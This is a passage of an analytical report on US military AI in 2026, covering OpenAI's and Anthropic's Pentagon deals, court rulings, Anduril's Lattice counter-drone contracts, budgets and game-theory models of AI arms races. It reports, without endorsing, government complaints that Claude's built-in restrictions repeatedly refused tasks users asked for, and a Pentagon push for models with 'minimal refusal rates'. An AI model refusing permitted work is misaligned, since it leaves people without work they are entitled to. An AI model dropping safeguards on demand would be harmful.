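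It is also unclear how far these limits apply to counter-drone defence. Altman's memo referred to both "autonomous lethal weapons" and "autonomous offensive weapons". An interceptor that chooses and destroys an uncrewed drone over a base is arguably neither. The published red line is not limited to lethal or offensive weapons, so it seems to cover such an interceptor. However, the agreement is between OpenAI and the Pentagon, and nothing public shows whether the same terms bind the partnership with Anduril.

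### Amendments, refusals and a resignation

On 2 March OpenAI announced additions to the contract that prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. These changes made the limit on surveillance much clearer, but OpenAI announced no change to the wording on autonomous weapons.

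Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*. She mainly objected that OpenAI had announced the deal before properly defining its safeguards. She also said that AI has an important role in national security and that she respected Altman. OpenAI replied that the agreement made its red lines clear and offered a workable way to support national security.

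A later dispute concerned how often OpenAI's models may refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document calling for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft and dropped it when the company objected. Neither side has released the full final contract, so outsiders cannot check this account, but even by OpenAI's telling, the Pentagon wanted models that seldom refuse.

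### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's actions in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August, Judge Lin in San Francisco ruled in the company's favour on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. The government had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company had no technical means of doing so. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but found that it had broken the law by going much further than that.

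The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law on 25 September, by two to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that relying on Claude was a risk. The judges noted that restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not to punish Anthropic for its views on regulating AI.

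The courts were therefore partly judging different kinds of risk. Lin asked whether Anthropic might sabotage its product, and found no evidence of it. The appeals court gave weight to the possibility that the product would refuse a task without any tampering. There is some evidence of this, but the refusals that the government repeatedly cited before Lin involved users at a public health agency who had the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The military used a version with fewer restrictions.

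The appeals court's ruling keeps Claude out of systems used by the military and its contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling threatens every defence contractor (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's article appeared.

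### Whether competition moved the limits

OpenAI dropped its general ban on military work first. Competition for Pentagon contracts does not clearly explain that change, which came ten months before Anthropic's deal with Palantir. In December 2024, OpenAI's leaders offered the limit to defensive systems as reassurance, but it did not extend to the company's later work. By February 2026, OpenAI was helping to develop voice control for drone swarms. Its limit on surveillance, however, became stricter. No public report shows that OpenAI has broken its cloud-only rule or let its models direct autonomous weapons, but most of this work is secret.

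Competition had a much clearer effect on Anthropic's position. The company kept its limits but lost its place in military systems, while the armed forces kept their access to advanced AI. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. xAI had already accepted "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI signed a contract that includes both the phrase and its own safeguards. Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that seven companies had agreements for classified work by 1 May. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports Michael's statement in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Claude.

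The pressure came from the Pentagon as well as from rival companies. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services, and he backed the demand with threats no competitor could make. But the Pentagon could insist on this term only if some capable supplier would accept it. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter urging their own companies to resist, and Axios judged at the time that replacing Claude could be far harder if the companies resisted together, but they never did.

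The outcome also weakens OpenAI's bargaining position. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the military depended on Claude for its most sensitive work and took months to replace it. Michael has since called relying on a single model a mistake, and the Pentagon now keeps several suppliers, so the next company to object will be easier to replace.

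## How counter-drone contracts connect to wider military AI

The Pentagon has chosen a single program, Anduril's Lattice, as the common command-and-control software for counter-drone systems, although it now keeps several suppliers of language models. It made the choice in March 2026 with an $87 million order, the first under an Army agreement that allows up to $20 billion of purchases from Anduril over ten years. Lattice also underlies the Army's new battlefield network, and Anduril has contracts for a vehicle that finds targets and for drones that fly beside fighter jets. Counter-drone orders have made some of this wider adoption easier, but most of it started earlier and would probably have gone ahead without them.

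### JIATF-401 and its choice of Lattice

Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401) coordinates counter-drone work across the American armed forces and other federal agencies. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to set it up in August 2025, according to DroneXL (2026). The task force replaced an older Pentagon office for small drones. Small Wars Journal reports that JIATF-401 answers directly to the deputy secretary and faces a review after three years.

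The task force runs an online marketplace where military units, other agencies and some allies can buy counter-drone equipment. In August 2026 the Pentagon linked it to a fast track for foreign military sales (Smith, 2026, *DOW Upgrades Counter-Drone Marketplace, Links It to FMS Fast Lane*). The marketplace offers products from many manufacturers, and these are much less useful if one company's radar cannot pass its tracks to another company's interceptor. JIATF-401's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said that tests and a visit to Ukraine had convinced him of the need for a common system. His remarks appear in *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses*, an article by the task force's own spokesman (Scher, 2026).

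Lattice became the common platform for any system bought through the marketplace, according to Defense One's *Anduril secures $87M contract for a common counter-unmanned C2 program* (2026). The Army had already picked it for counter-drone fire control the previous autumn, and JIATF-401 extended that choice to the other services and to civilian agencies.

### Buying without a new competition

A federal agency that wants new software normally has to describe what it needs, invite bids, compare them and negotiate a contract with the winner. The Army's agreement of 13 March 2026 sets terms and prices for Anduril's commercial products in advance, so any federal agency can order them through the Army's contracting office without negotiating its own agreement. For example, a border agency that wanted Lattice to connect the radars at a crossing could place an order, which officials call a task order,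 at the agreed price without first comparing Lattice with a rival product.

The agreement replaced more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements, according to the U.S. Army (2026). It runs for five years, with an option for five more, and covers both hardware and software. Anduril's products range from drones to virtual-reality headsets, so an agency that first uses the agreement for counter-drone software can later use it to buy something different.

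The pricing also encourages agencies to use the agreement. Every order counts towards annual volume discounts, so one agency's purchases can lower the price for the rest. Matthew Steckman, Anduril's chief business officer, told reporters to expect "a push to centralize" defence and other federal spending under the agreement.

The Army has promised that the agreement "will not substitute for competition on any future programs". Whether it keeps that promise depends partly on how officials describe what they need. They can order Lattice if they ask for it by name, but if they ask for software that connects sensors to weapons, other companies could offer it too, and the promise implies that the Army should invite them to bid. Competition has not disappeared, since three months after signing the agreement the Army was still choosing between Anduril and Lockheed Martin for its battlefield network.

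The Army has a similar agreement with the data company Palantir. In July 2025 it merged 75 Palantir contracts into one (U.S. Army, 2025), with a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years, according to *Army, Anduril enter into new $20B enterprise agreement* (Nextgov, 2026). Agencies can also set up their own contracts. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security set up a separate $1.5 billion counter-drone contract with 12 companies, according to *12 Companies Win Spots on DHS $1.5B Counter-Drone IDIQ* (Smith, 2026).

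### Where Lattice reappears, and where only Anduril does

Counter-drone contracts connect most closely to Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new battlefield network. NGC2 gives commanders shared data from sensors, weapons and AI programs, which exchange information through Lattice. A radar that already works with Lattice at an American base should therefore need less work before a combat division can use it. DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026) reports that the first part of the contract, worth $162.8 million, will take NGC2 to I Corps, which commands four divisions in the Pacific.

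The network does not yet connect everything. During a large test in the Mojave Desert in July, soldiers used new drones that had no link to NGC2. Some computers also overheated, and soldiers cooled them with T-shirts soaked in ice water.

TITAN, short for Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, is a vehicle-mounted station that collects data from satellites, aircraft, drones and ground sensors. Its AI programs search the data for possible targets and recommend them for long-range weapons. Palantir leads the project and received $127 million of the latest production order, while Anduril received $65 million to build the vehicle-mounted hardware, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (2026). Anduril's part of the contract doesn't include Lattice, but several TITAN vehicles used Lattice in the Mojave test to connect with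 one another and cover more targets.

A TITAN manager promised that there would always be "a human on the loop". But he also said that analysts approve or reject each target before it goes to a unit that can strike it, which is closer to having a human in the loop. A commander then decides whether to fire, so two people may review a strike, but the analyst mainly sees targets the software has picked out.

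The Air Force's drone wingmen are uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside fighter jets. In June 2026 Anduril and General Atomics won contracts to build the first of them, and six other companies will compete to develop the software that flies them (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). Anduril, which also supplies counter-drone defence, markets a version of Lattice for such aircraft, but it is not one of the six companies, so it is unclear whether the wingmen will use Lattice.

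These differences matter because the same Lattice software can be used for both defence and attack, whereas two products bought from one company do not necessarily share software. Lattice can send a hostile drone's position to an interceptor and a truck's position to a missile battery. CSIS argues that the American military's definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that selects targets and directs force, as well as the weapon itself. Under that definition, regulators would have to examine how each unit sets up a system like Lattice, because one unit might use it only to display tracks and another to assign weapons.

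The most direct link between counter-drone defence and attack is a contract awarded in May 2026 by JIATF-401, a task force that exists to stop drones. The three-year counter-drone contract with Perennial Autonomy has a ceiling of $500 million and covers Hornet strike drones as well as Merops interceptors and Bumblebee quadcopters, according to Scher (2026), in *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract*. A Hornet might serve counter-drone defence by destroying enemy drones before launch, but it could hit other ground targets just as well. Scher writes that people keep the authority to use lethal force.

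### Falcon Peak 26.2 and the cost of switching

Falcon Peak is a series of counter-drone exercises run by US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland. The fourth, Falcon Peak 26.2, took place in September 2026 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, in desert similar to that along the Mexican border. Companies tested interceptor drones, shotgun-based weapons and sensors. Vincent (2026) reports in *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* that the companies also had to feed their sensor data, radar tracks and targeting data into Lattice.

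At least 20 companies took part in the test. Robert Fletcher, who leads the sensor team at Yuma, said that customers previously usually had their own version of Lattice and connected other systems to it. This time, he said, the test organisation had Lattice, and the companies were "integrating into our infrastructure". Connecting to Lattice was therefore part of the test their products had to pass.

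A common platform reduces the number of connections engineers have to build. If 20 products all exchanged data directly, they might need a separate connection for each pair, or 190 in all (20 × 19 / 2). If each product connects to Lattice instead, they need only 20. A base can then replace a poor radar with a better one without changing every weapon that uses its data.

The same arrangement makes Lattice harder to replace. A rival platform might need 20 new connections before it could offer buyers the same choice of equipment, and each new product that works with Lattice adds to that number. Companies would have little reason to build these connections until the rival had customers, who would have little reason to switch until it supported their equipment. Economists call this lock-in, which means a customer stays with a product because leaving is expensive, even if a better one exists.

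The strength of the lock-in depends on how much work each new connection takes. Anduril has said that Lattice connected to an unfamiliar sensor and weapon within hours in an earlier trial at Yuma. If most connections are that quick and rivals can match that speed, writing 20 new ones is no great obstacle. Security approval may take longer. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy officer, puts the usual time to clear AI software for a military network at three to six months or more. The Army often needs separate approval for its office networks and for computers in the field. Crews would also have to learn new screens and procedures, perhaps during a war.

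Open interfaces would reduce the problem. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered programme managers to make suppliers of AI systems document their interfaces well enough for other companies to use them without the main contractor's help. A rival could then use the connections that companies had already written for Lattice. Anduril supports the general idea, saying that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command system, but that position would still allow one company to control the layer that all the others depend on. Running the same sensors and weapons on a competitor's platform would show whether the interfaces are open in practice, but as far as is publicly known, Falcon Peak did not include such a test.

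### Ten contracts meant to avoid a single vendor

A week after reporters visited Falcon Peak, JIATF-401 and the Army announced ten contracts for Domestic Shield, a programme to protect bases and other important sites from drones. Brent Ingraham, the Army's acquisition head, said "we don't want to be locked into a single vendor" as the threat changes. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (2026) lists contracts worth up to $500 million each for Allen Control Systems, Digital Force Technologies, DroneShield, Napatree Technology, RADA Technologies, SRC and L3Harris WESCAM. Echodyne and PVP Advanced EO Systems have contracts worth up to $250 million each, and SmartShooter, which makes the SMASH rifle sight, has one worth up to $150 million.

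Anduril is not among the ten suppliers, so the contracts spread the work. They give buyers more choice of sensors and weapons, and Ingraham said they also include command-and-control systems. But JIATF-401 has made Anduril's Lattice the common platform for its marketplace. Unless it changes that decision, the new suppliers will mostly compete to provide equipment that works with Lattice. That would make Lattice more useful and harder to leave, so the Army could become more dependent on Anduril even if it avoids depending on any one radar company.

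These are indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity (IDIQ) contracts. Each sets a maximum, and the government places orders as it needs equipment. Ross said that a large IDIQ contract also helps a company raise money to build up stock, because investors can expect further orders. Smaller suppliers may therefore grow before the government has bought much from them.

### Ceilings, orders and the 2027 budget

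The ten Domestic Shield contracts had a combined ceiling of $4.15 billion, but the government had obligated (legally committed itself to pay) only $50 million when JIATF-401 announced them. This is about 1.2 per cent of the ceiling, or an average of $5 million per company. News reports often don't distinguish between the ceiling and the obligated amount. For example, according to the web summary of Smith's *Army Awards 10 Counter-Drone IDIQs Worth $4.2B* (2026), seven of the companies "each received $500 million".

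The table compares the ceilings with the first firm amounts. The firm amount for NGC2 differs from the others because it is the value of the contract's first period, which may not all have been obligated at once.

| Contract | Ceiling | First firm amount | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril enterprise agreement, March 2026 | $20 billion | $87 million (first new order) | 0.4% |
| Perennial Autonomy, May 2026 | $500 million | Not published | Unknown |
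| Ten Domestic Shield contracts, September 2026 | $4.15 billion | $50 million (obligated) | 1.2% |
| NGC2, October 2026 | $1.8 billion | $162.8 million (first period) | 9% |

Other known counter-drone orders are also far below the headline figures. Edwards (2026) reports in *AV Books JIATF-401 Purchase Order for Titan MS C-UAS* that JIATF-401 ordered $80.5 million of equipment for Domestic Shield in July from the drone maker AeroVironment, now called AV. Vance (2026), in *JIATF-401 Expands C-UAS for USSOUTHCOM*, reports a little over $25 million in awards for US forces in Latin America.

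The first known order under the ten new contracts, announced on 6 October, was for $10.24 million of radar from SRC, according to Nexithon Technologies' *JIATF-401 Puts $4.15B of Counter-Drone IDIQs on the Shelf* (2026). That order may be part of the original $50 million. The article also mentions roughly $500 million of radar work by the next day, but this may be a maximum rather than actual orders, since it matches the ceiling of a single contract. JIATF-401 said in September that it had awarded more than $5 billion in counter-drone contracts and aimed to reach $7 billion by the end of October, but those figures are also ceilings.

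Further orders depend on the 2027 budget. The Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion, but on 1 September Congress passed a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps spending at the previous year's level. Hadley (2026), in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*, gives that level as $838.5 billion, 44 per cent below the request, and says such laws typically don't allow new programmes to start.

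The temporary funding law ran until 11 December. On 8 December, leaders of both parties on the House Appropriations Committee introduced another that would last until 19 March 2027, according to Marcia Smith's *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027* (2026). It still needed votes in both chambers, and the Senate was working on a much broader bill. The House version would give full-year funding only to Congress itself, military construction and veterans' programmes, so weapons purchases would stay under the temporary limits (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026).

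The Pentagon's budget request included about $75 billion for drones and counter-drone technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The largest share, $54.6 billion, would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office set up in 2025 to speed up the purchase of drones and other uncrewed systems. Its budget would grow about 240-fold, from $225.9 million the year before. This overstates the growth in drone spending because, according to a Pentagon official who spoke to Task & Purpose, the request combines all the department's uncrewed programmes for the first time, including training and maintenance.

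MeriTalk reports a $20.6 billion request for counter-drone systems, of which $14.4 billion falls within a $53.6 billion initiative called Drone Dominance. A Pentagon official gave the same $53.6 billion figure for the uncrewed programmes the Pentagon wants to bring together. If both figures describe the same money, more than a quarter of it is for stopping drones, and the widely reported $75 billion total counts that $14.4 billion twice.

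Nearly all of the money requested for DAWG depends on a reconciliation bill, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026). Reconciliation is a budget procedure that Republicans used in 2025 to pass spending with only their own votes. That will be much harder after Democrats take control of the House on 3 January 2027. The request is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but not of what it will be able to buy.

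### From Replicator to an Autonomous Warfare Command

In August 2023, before it set up JIATF-401, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within about two years, mainly to counter China's larger forces. A second phase, Replicator 2, focused on defence against drones. The programme's results are hard to judge from public information. Puresource News, an anonymous website and so a weak source, says the programme had stalled by 2025 and was criticised in Congress for lack of progress.

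DroneXL quotes a Pentagon statement that Replicator's whole portfolio moved to DAWG. JIATF-401 used Replicator 2 to list priority sites and assess gaps in their defences, according to the U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 marks 100 days of counter-drone operations*. The Pentagon has since placed DAWG and JIATF-401 under one manager for uncrewed systems, according to the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*. That manager oversees funding for both attack drones and counter-drone systems.

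The broader push for military AI comes from a strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. In the memo, published by the Department of War (2026), he calls for an "AI-first" force and sets up seven projects:

- Swarm Forge brings combat units and technology companies together to test new ways of fighting with and against AI.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.
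- Ender's Foundry improves simulations.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into weapons within hours.
- Project Grant looks for more active ways to deter rivals.
- GenAI.mil gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models.
- Enterprise Agents applies AI agents to administrative work.

None of the seven is specifically for counter-drone defence, and drones do not appear in the unclassified text. Hegseth justifies the strategy by describing military AI as a race, and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. He wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Exercises that make no real use of AI may lose funding.

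Hegseth's memo offers no evidence for putting speed ahead of alignment, and it sets that one priority for situations where the right balance surely varies. A base that faces drone attacks every night may lose lives while it waits for better software. Around an American airport in peacetime, where most drones belong to hobbyists, a few more months of testing would do less harm and a mistaken shot could be worse.

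In a speech on the strategy, Hegseth listed testing among the barriers to remove, Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Practice has been slower than the speech suggests. Courtney points out that approvals lasting three to six months cannot meet a 30-day target, and that the services have no common standard for how much test evidence an AI system needs. Congress, by contrast, has required the Pentagon to set standards for testing and security. In November 2026 the CDAO, the office in charge of the strategy, became the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems (2026).

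The Pentagon also plans a permanent command for autonomous warfare. Hegseth told a congressional committee on 29 April that he would soon announce it. It would be a "sub-unified command", meaning it would sit below one of the existing major commands. In December, DefenseScoop reported on an internal memo, dated 30 November, that set a target of 1 October 2027 for the new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, is creating a separate organisation with a similar name, according to DefenseScoop (2026). A permanent command could write doctrine and request new equipment every year, so demand for autonomous systems would no longer depend on a temporary initiative like Replicator.

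### Cause or common demand

The order of events suggests that counter-drone work did not cause most of this adoption. Replicator began with attack drones and later turned to counter-drone defence. Anduril already had more than 120 purchasing arrangements with the Pentagon when JIATF-401 placed its order, and the Army was already building NGC2 on Lattice. Palantir won the contract for TITAN prototypes in 2024. OpenAI's agreement for classified networks and its part in the drone-swarm contest were separate from its counter-drone partnership with Anduril.

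The same wars created demand for both attack drones and defences against them. Ukraine showed the value of cheap attack drones and cheap interceptors, and a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop (2026) that American forces needed to learn from how Ukraine uses drones against drones. An army that faces thousands of drones has reason to buy both defences and drones of its own, even if neither purchase leads to the other.

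Counter-drone work still influenced some wider contracts. Scher, the task force's spokesman, credits JIATF-401 with having "championed" the Anduril agreement, and the Army's announcement quotes Ross on the agreement's importance for counter-drone defence. Scher has an interest in giving the task force credit, and the Army might have merged its Anduril contracts anyway, as it had done with Palantir's. But the need for counter-drone defence was urgent and fairly uncontroversial, which probably made the agreement easier to approve. The agreement's ceiling is about 230 times the size of the counter-drone order that came first.

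Counter-drone contracts probably affect Lattice the most. Companies that connect their products to Lattice for counter-drone work also make it more useful to NGC2, and crews who learn it at a base can use it in a combat unit. The Perennial Autonomy contract is a smaller but clearer case, since it pays for strike drones under a counter-drone label. The effect on TITAN and the drone wingmen looks slight.

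Future orders under the Anduril agreement would give a better measure of this influence. If agencies that started with counter-drone software later bought other Anduril products, the influence would be larger than it now appears. Outsiders may see only some of these orders, because when reporters asked whether the company would announce every purchase, Steckman said it would continue to publicise major awards.

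## The argument that military advantage forces states to adopt AI weapons

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth justified his January strategy, which puts speed ahead of caution, by describing military AI as a race. In 2015 AI and robotics researchers who opposed autonomous weapons used the same idea as a warning, writing in an open letter that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with such weapons. A year later Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States should do if its rivals handed decisions to machines that proved faster than people: "even if they're bad, how would we respond?" Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) quotes both the letter and Work's question.

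Some people believe that states have little choice about adopting AI weapons, even if all states would be safer without them. The argument for this belief is serious, but it often proves less than its supporters think. Under many plausible conditions, a state has reason to adopt AI weapons only if it expects its rivals to do so.

### The argument in six steps

1. AI weapons give an armed force an advantage over rivals that do without them.
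2. Those rivals can acquire them too.
3. No state can verify that its rivals are holding back.
4. Falling behind is more dangerous than using AI weapons that may fail.
5. Each state therefore adopts them.
6. Once all have them, the advantages largely cancel out but the dangers remain, so every state is less safe than if none had adopted them.

Counter-drone defence provides good evidence that AI can give an advantage. In the depot example, when radar detected the drones only 3 km away, a crew without software could not engage any of them, while an automatic system could engage two. There is also reason to think rivals can catch up. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition, because they show which systems work and help those systems spread.

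Verification is difficult because the same launcher may have both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. The claim that falling behind is worse than the risks of adoption has the least support, since nobody has measured either danger.

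### Two states and four outcomes

Suppose states A and B each decide once whether to adopt AI weapons. The numbers below are illustrative scores for each state's security, with A's score listed first. Higher scores are better, and they do not yet include the risk that the weapons fail.

| | B refrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| A adopts | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B refrains, A scores 7 by adopting and 6 by refraining. If B adopts, A scores 3 by adopting and 1 by refraining. Whatever B does, A therefore does better by adopting, and the same is true for B. So both adopt and score 3 each, although they would have scored 6 each if both had refrained.

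Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) proves that two conditions guarantee this outcome when the players choose only once: each does better by adopting, no matter what the others do, and all would do better if all refrained. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because A would adopt even if it were certain that B would refrain.

Now suppose that AI weapons may fail, for example by shooting down their own side's aircraft, and that this risk lowers an adopting state's score by r points.

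| Cost of failures (r) | If the rival refrains | If the rival adopts | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Adopt (6.5 against 6) | Adopt (2.5 against 1) | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | Refrain (6 against 5.5) | Adopt (1.5 against 1) | Stag hunt |
| 2.5 | Refrain (6 against 4.5) | Refrain (1 against 0.5) | No reason to race |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone, and if one leaves to do so, the rest get nothing. Each hunter prefers the stag, but one who expects the others to leave should go after a rabbit too. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis uses both games to explain why states that want peace may still arm against each other.

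The six-step argument does not establish which of these games states are playing. If falling behind is worse than the risks of adoption, then r is below 2, and a state should adopt AI weapons when its rival does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if r is below 1, so that a state also does better by adopting when its rival refrains. If r is between 1 and 2, both states would prefer that neither adopted, and each joins a race only if it expects the other to.

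Each state's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. With r at 1.5, let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will refrain. A's average score is 6p + 1(1 − p) if it refrains and 5.5p + 1.5(1 − p) if it adopts, so refraining is better when p is above one half. A state that cannot verify what its rival is doing may well put p below one half and adopt a weapon that it would rather nobody had.

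In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In their model, two powers choose whether to race or pause. If both think that losing control of the AI would do little harm, they race. If they expect more harm, each may pause if it trusts the other to do the same. If they expect still more, both pause whether or not they trust each other. When one power is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the other races to catch up.

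This result applies only partly to weapons. An uncontrolled superintelligence would harm both powers, whereas an interceptor that hits the wrong aircraft mainly harms the state that launched it or that state's allies, which gives that state its own reason to be careful. But an error that starts a war harms both sides, and a state that considers only its own share of the harm will adopt AI weapons too readily.

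### Repeated choices and inspection

Rivals usually face this choice repeatedly, which can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B both refrain, but each will adopt AI weapons permanently if it discovers that the other has. Each government values next year's security at 70 per cent of this year's, the year after at 49 per cent, and so on. With the payoffs in the first table, permanent restraint is worth 20 points in total (6/0.3).

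If A secretly adopts the weapons, it scores 7 a year until B finds out and 3 a year after that. A's total is 14 if B takes one year to notice and 18.8 if B takes three, both below the 20 it would get by not cheating. If B takes four years, the total is 20.1, so A does better by cheating. Imperfect inspection can therefore work, provided B detects cheating and responds before A gains much.

The calculation also assumes that B can still respond. If A could win a war with its secret advantage before B noticed, the threat of later retaliation would not deter it. Jervis argues that states that can survive a surprise attack find it easier to trust others, because they can wait for clear evidence before reacting. In the stag hunt above, slightly raising the payoff of the state left behind, from 1 to 1.25, lowers the confidence it needs in the other's cooperation from one half to one third. A reserve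 of ordinary guns and trained crews, or factories that can quickly expand production, might improve its position in this way.

Jervis also recommends dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that each side risks little at a time. This suits some parts of military AI better than others. Inspectors could count launchers or attend tests, but a promise to keep requiring a person's approval is much harder to check. A crew could turn off the approval setting, then turn it back on before the inspectors arrived. Records of past engagements would help only if the other side trusted them.

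### Richardson's equations

States also decide how many weapons to build. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pacifist, modelled this decision with two equations. In the notation of *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model*, they are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' stocks of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those stocks grow. The terms k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how much the burden of its own arms holds it back. The terms g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead a state to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

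A stops adding arms when dx/dt is zero, which happens when x = (ky + g)/a. If B adds one unit, A's stopping point rises by k/a units. B then responds to each of those units with l/b units of its own. A full round therefore multiplies the original increase by (k/a) × (l/b), or kl/ab. If kl is less than ab, each round is smaller than the one before and the stocks level off, but they grow without limit if kl is greater than ab.

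Solving the equations exactly gives the same condition. Any departure from the balance point changes over time in proportion to e^(λt), where λ satisfies λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. The equation has two real solutions, with sum −(a + b) and product ab − kl. If ab is greater than kl, both are negative and the departure fades. If kl is greater, one is positive and the departure grows exponentially.

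Suppose both states start with $20 billion of AI weapons, with a = b = 0.4 and g = h = $10 billion a year. The table shows each state's stock, calculated in yearly steps, for a weak reaction (k = l = 0.2) and a strong one (k = l = 0.5).

| Year | Weak reaction: kl = 0.04, ab = 0.16 | Strong reaction: kl = 0.25, ab = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 1 | $26 billion | $32 billion |
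| 5 | $40 billion | $93 billion |
| 10 | $47 billion | $211 billion |
| 20 | $50 billion | $707 billion |

Both states arm in both cases, and the two cases might be hard to tell apart in the first few years. With the weak reaction, however, the stocks level off at $50 billion. Because the condition depends on the product of k and l, one state that reacts weakly can prevent a runaway race. If A reacts very strongly (k = 0.8) but B only slightly (l = 0.1), kl is 0.08 and the stocks still level off.

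Jervis thinks the model fits Europe before the First World War, when states sharply adjusted their defence budgets in response to one another. But as Ron Smith points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, Richardson did not specify exactly what x and y measure, so nobody can test the model without first interpreting them. This is a particular problem for AI, since an army can copy a program to a thousand launchers at almost no cost. The equations also assume that states react automatically, which leaves out the possibility that two governments recognise the pattern and agree to stop.

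### Whether defence has the advantage

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis argues that its severity depends on whether defence is easier than attack and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. These two factors combine to give four possible situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
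|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Most dangerous: arms races are likely, and so are first strikes | Some danger, but states can often be secure together |
| Weapons can be told apart | Attack is tempting, but aggressors give themselves away | Safest |

Jervis judges which side has the advantage by comparing what the attacker spends with what the defender must spend to offset it. By this test, cheap interceptors seem to favour defence strongly, because at a 60 per cent success rate, stopping a Shahed costs between a fifteenth and a third of the drone's price.

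However, an attacker can choose where to strike, while the defender has to protect every likely target. Suppose the attacker has 300 Shahed drones that cost $35,000 each, or $10.5 million in total. If each drone costs about $5,000 to stop, the interceptors for one site cost $1.5 million. A defender who has 20 sites and cannot move interceptors between them in time needs $30 million worth, because all 300 drones could attack any one site. With more than seven sites, the defender spends more than the attacker, even before paying for radars, launchers and crews. Faster drones, such as Russia's jet-powered models, also raise the cost of defence.

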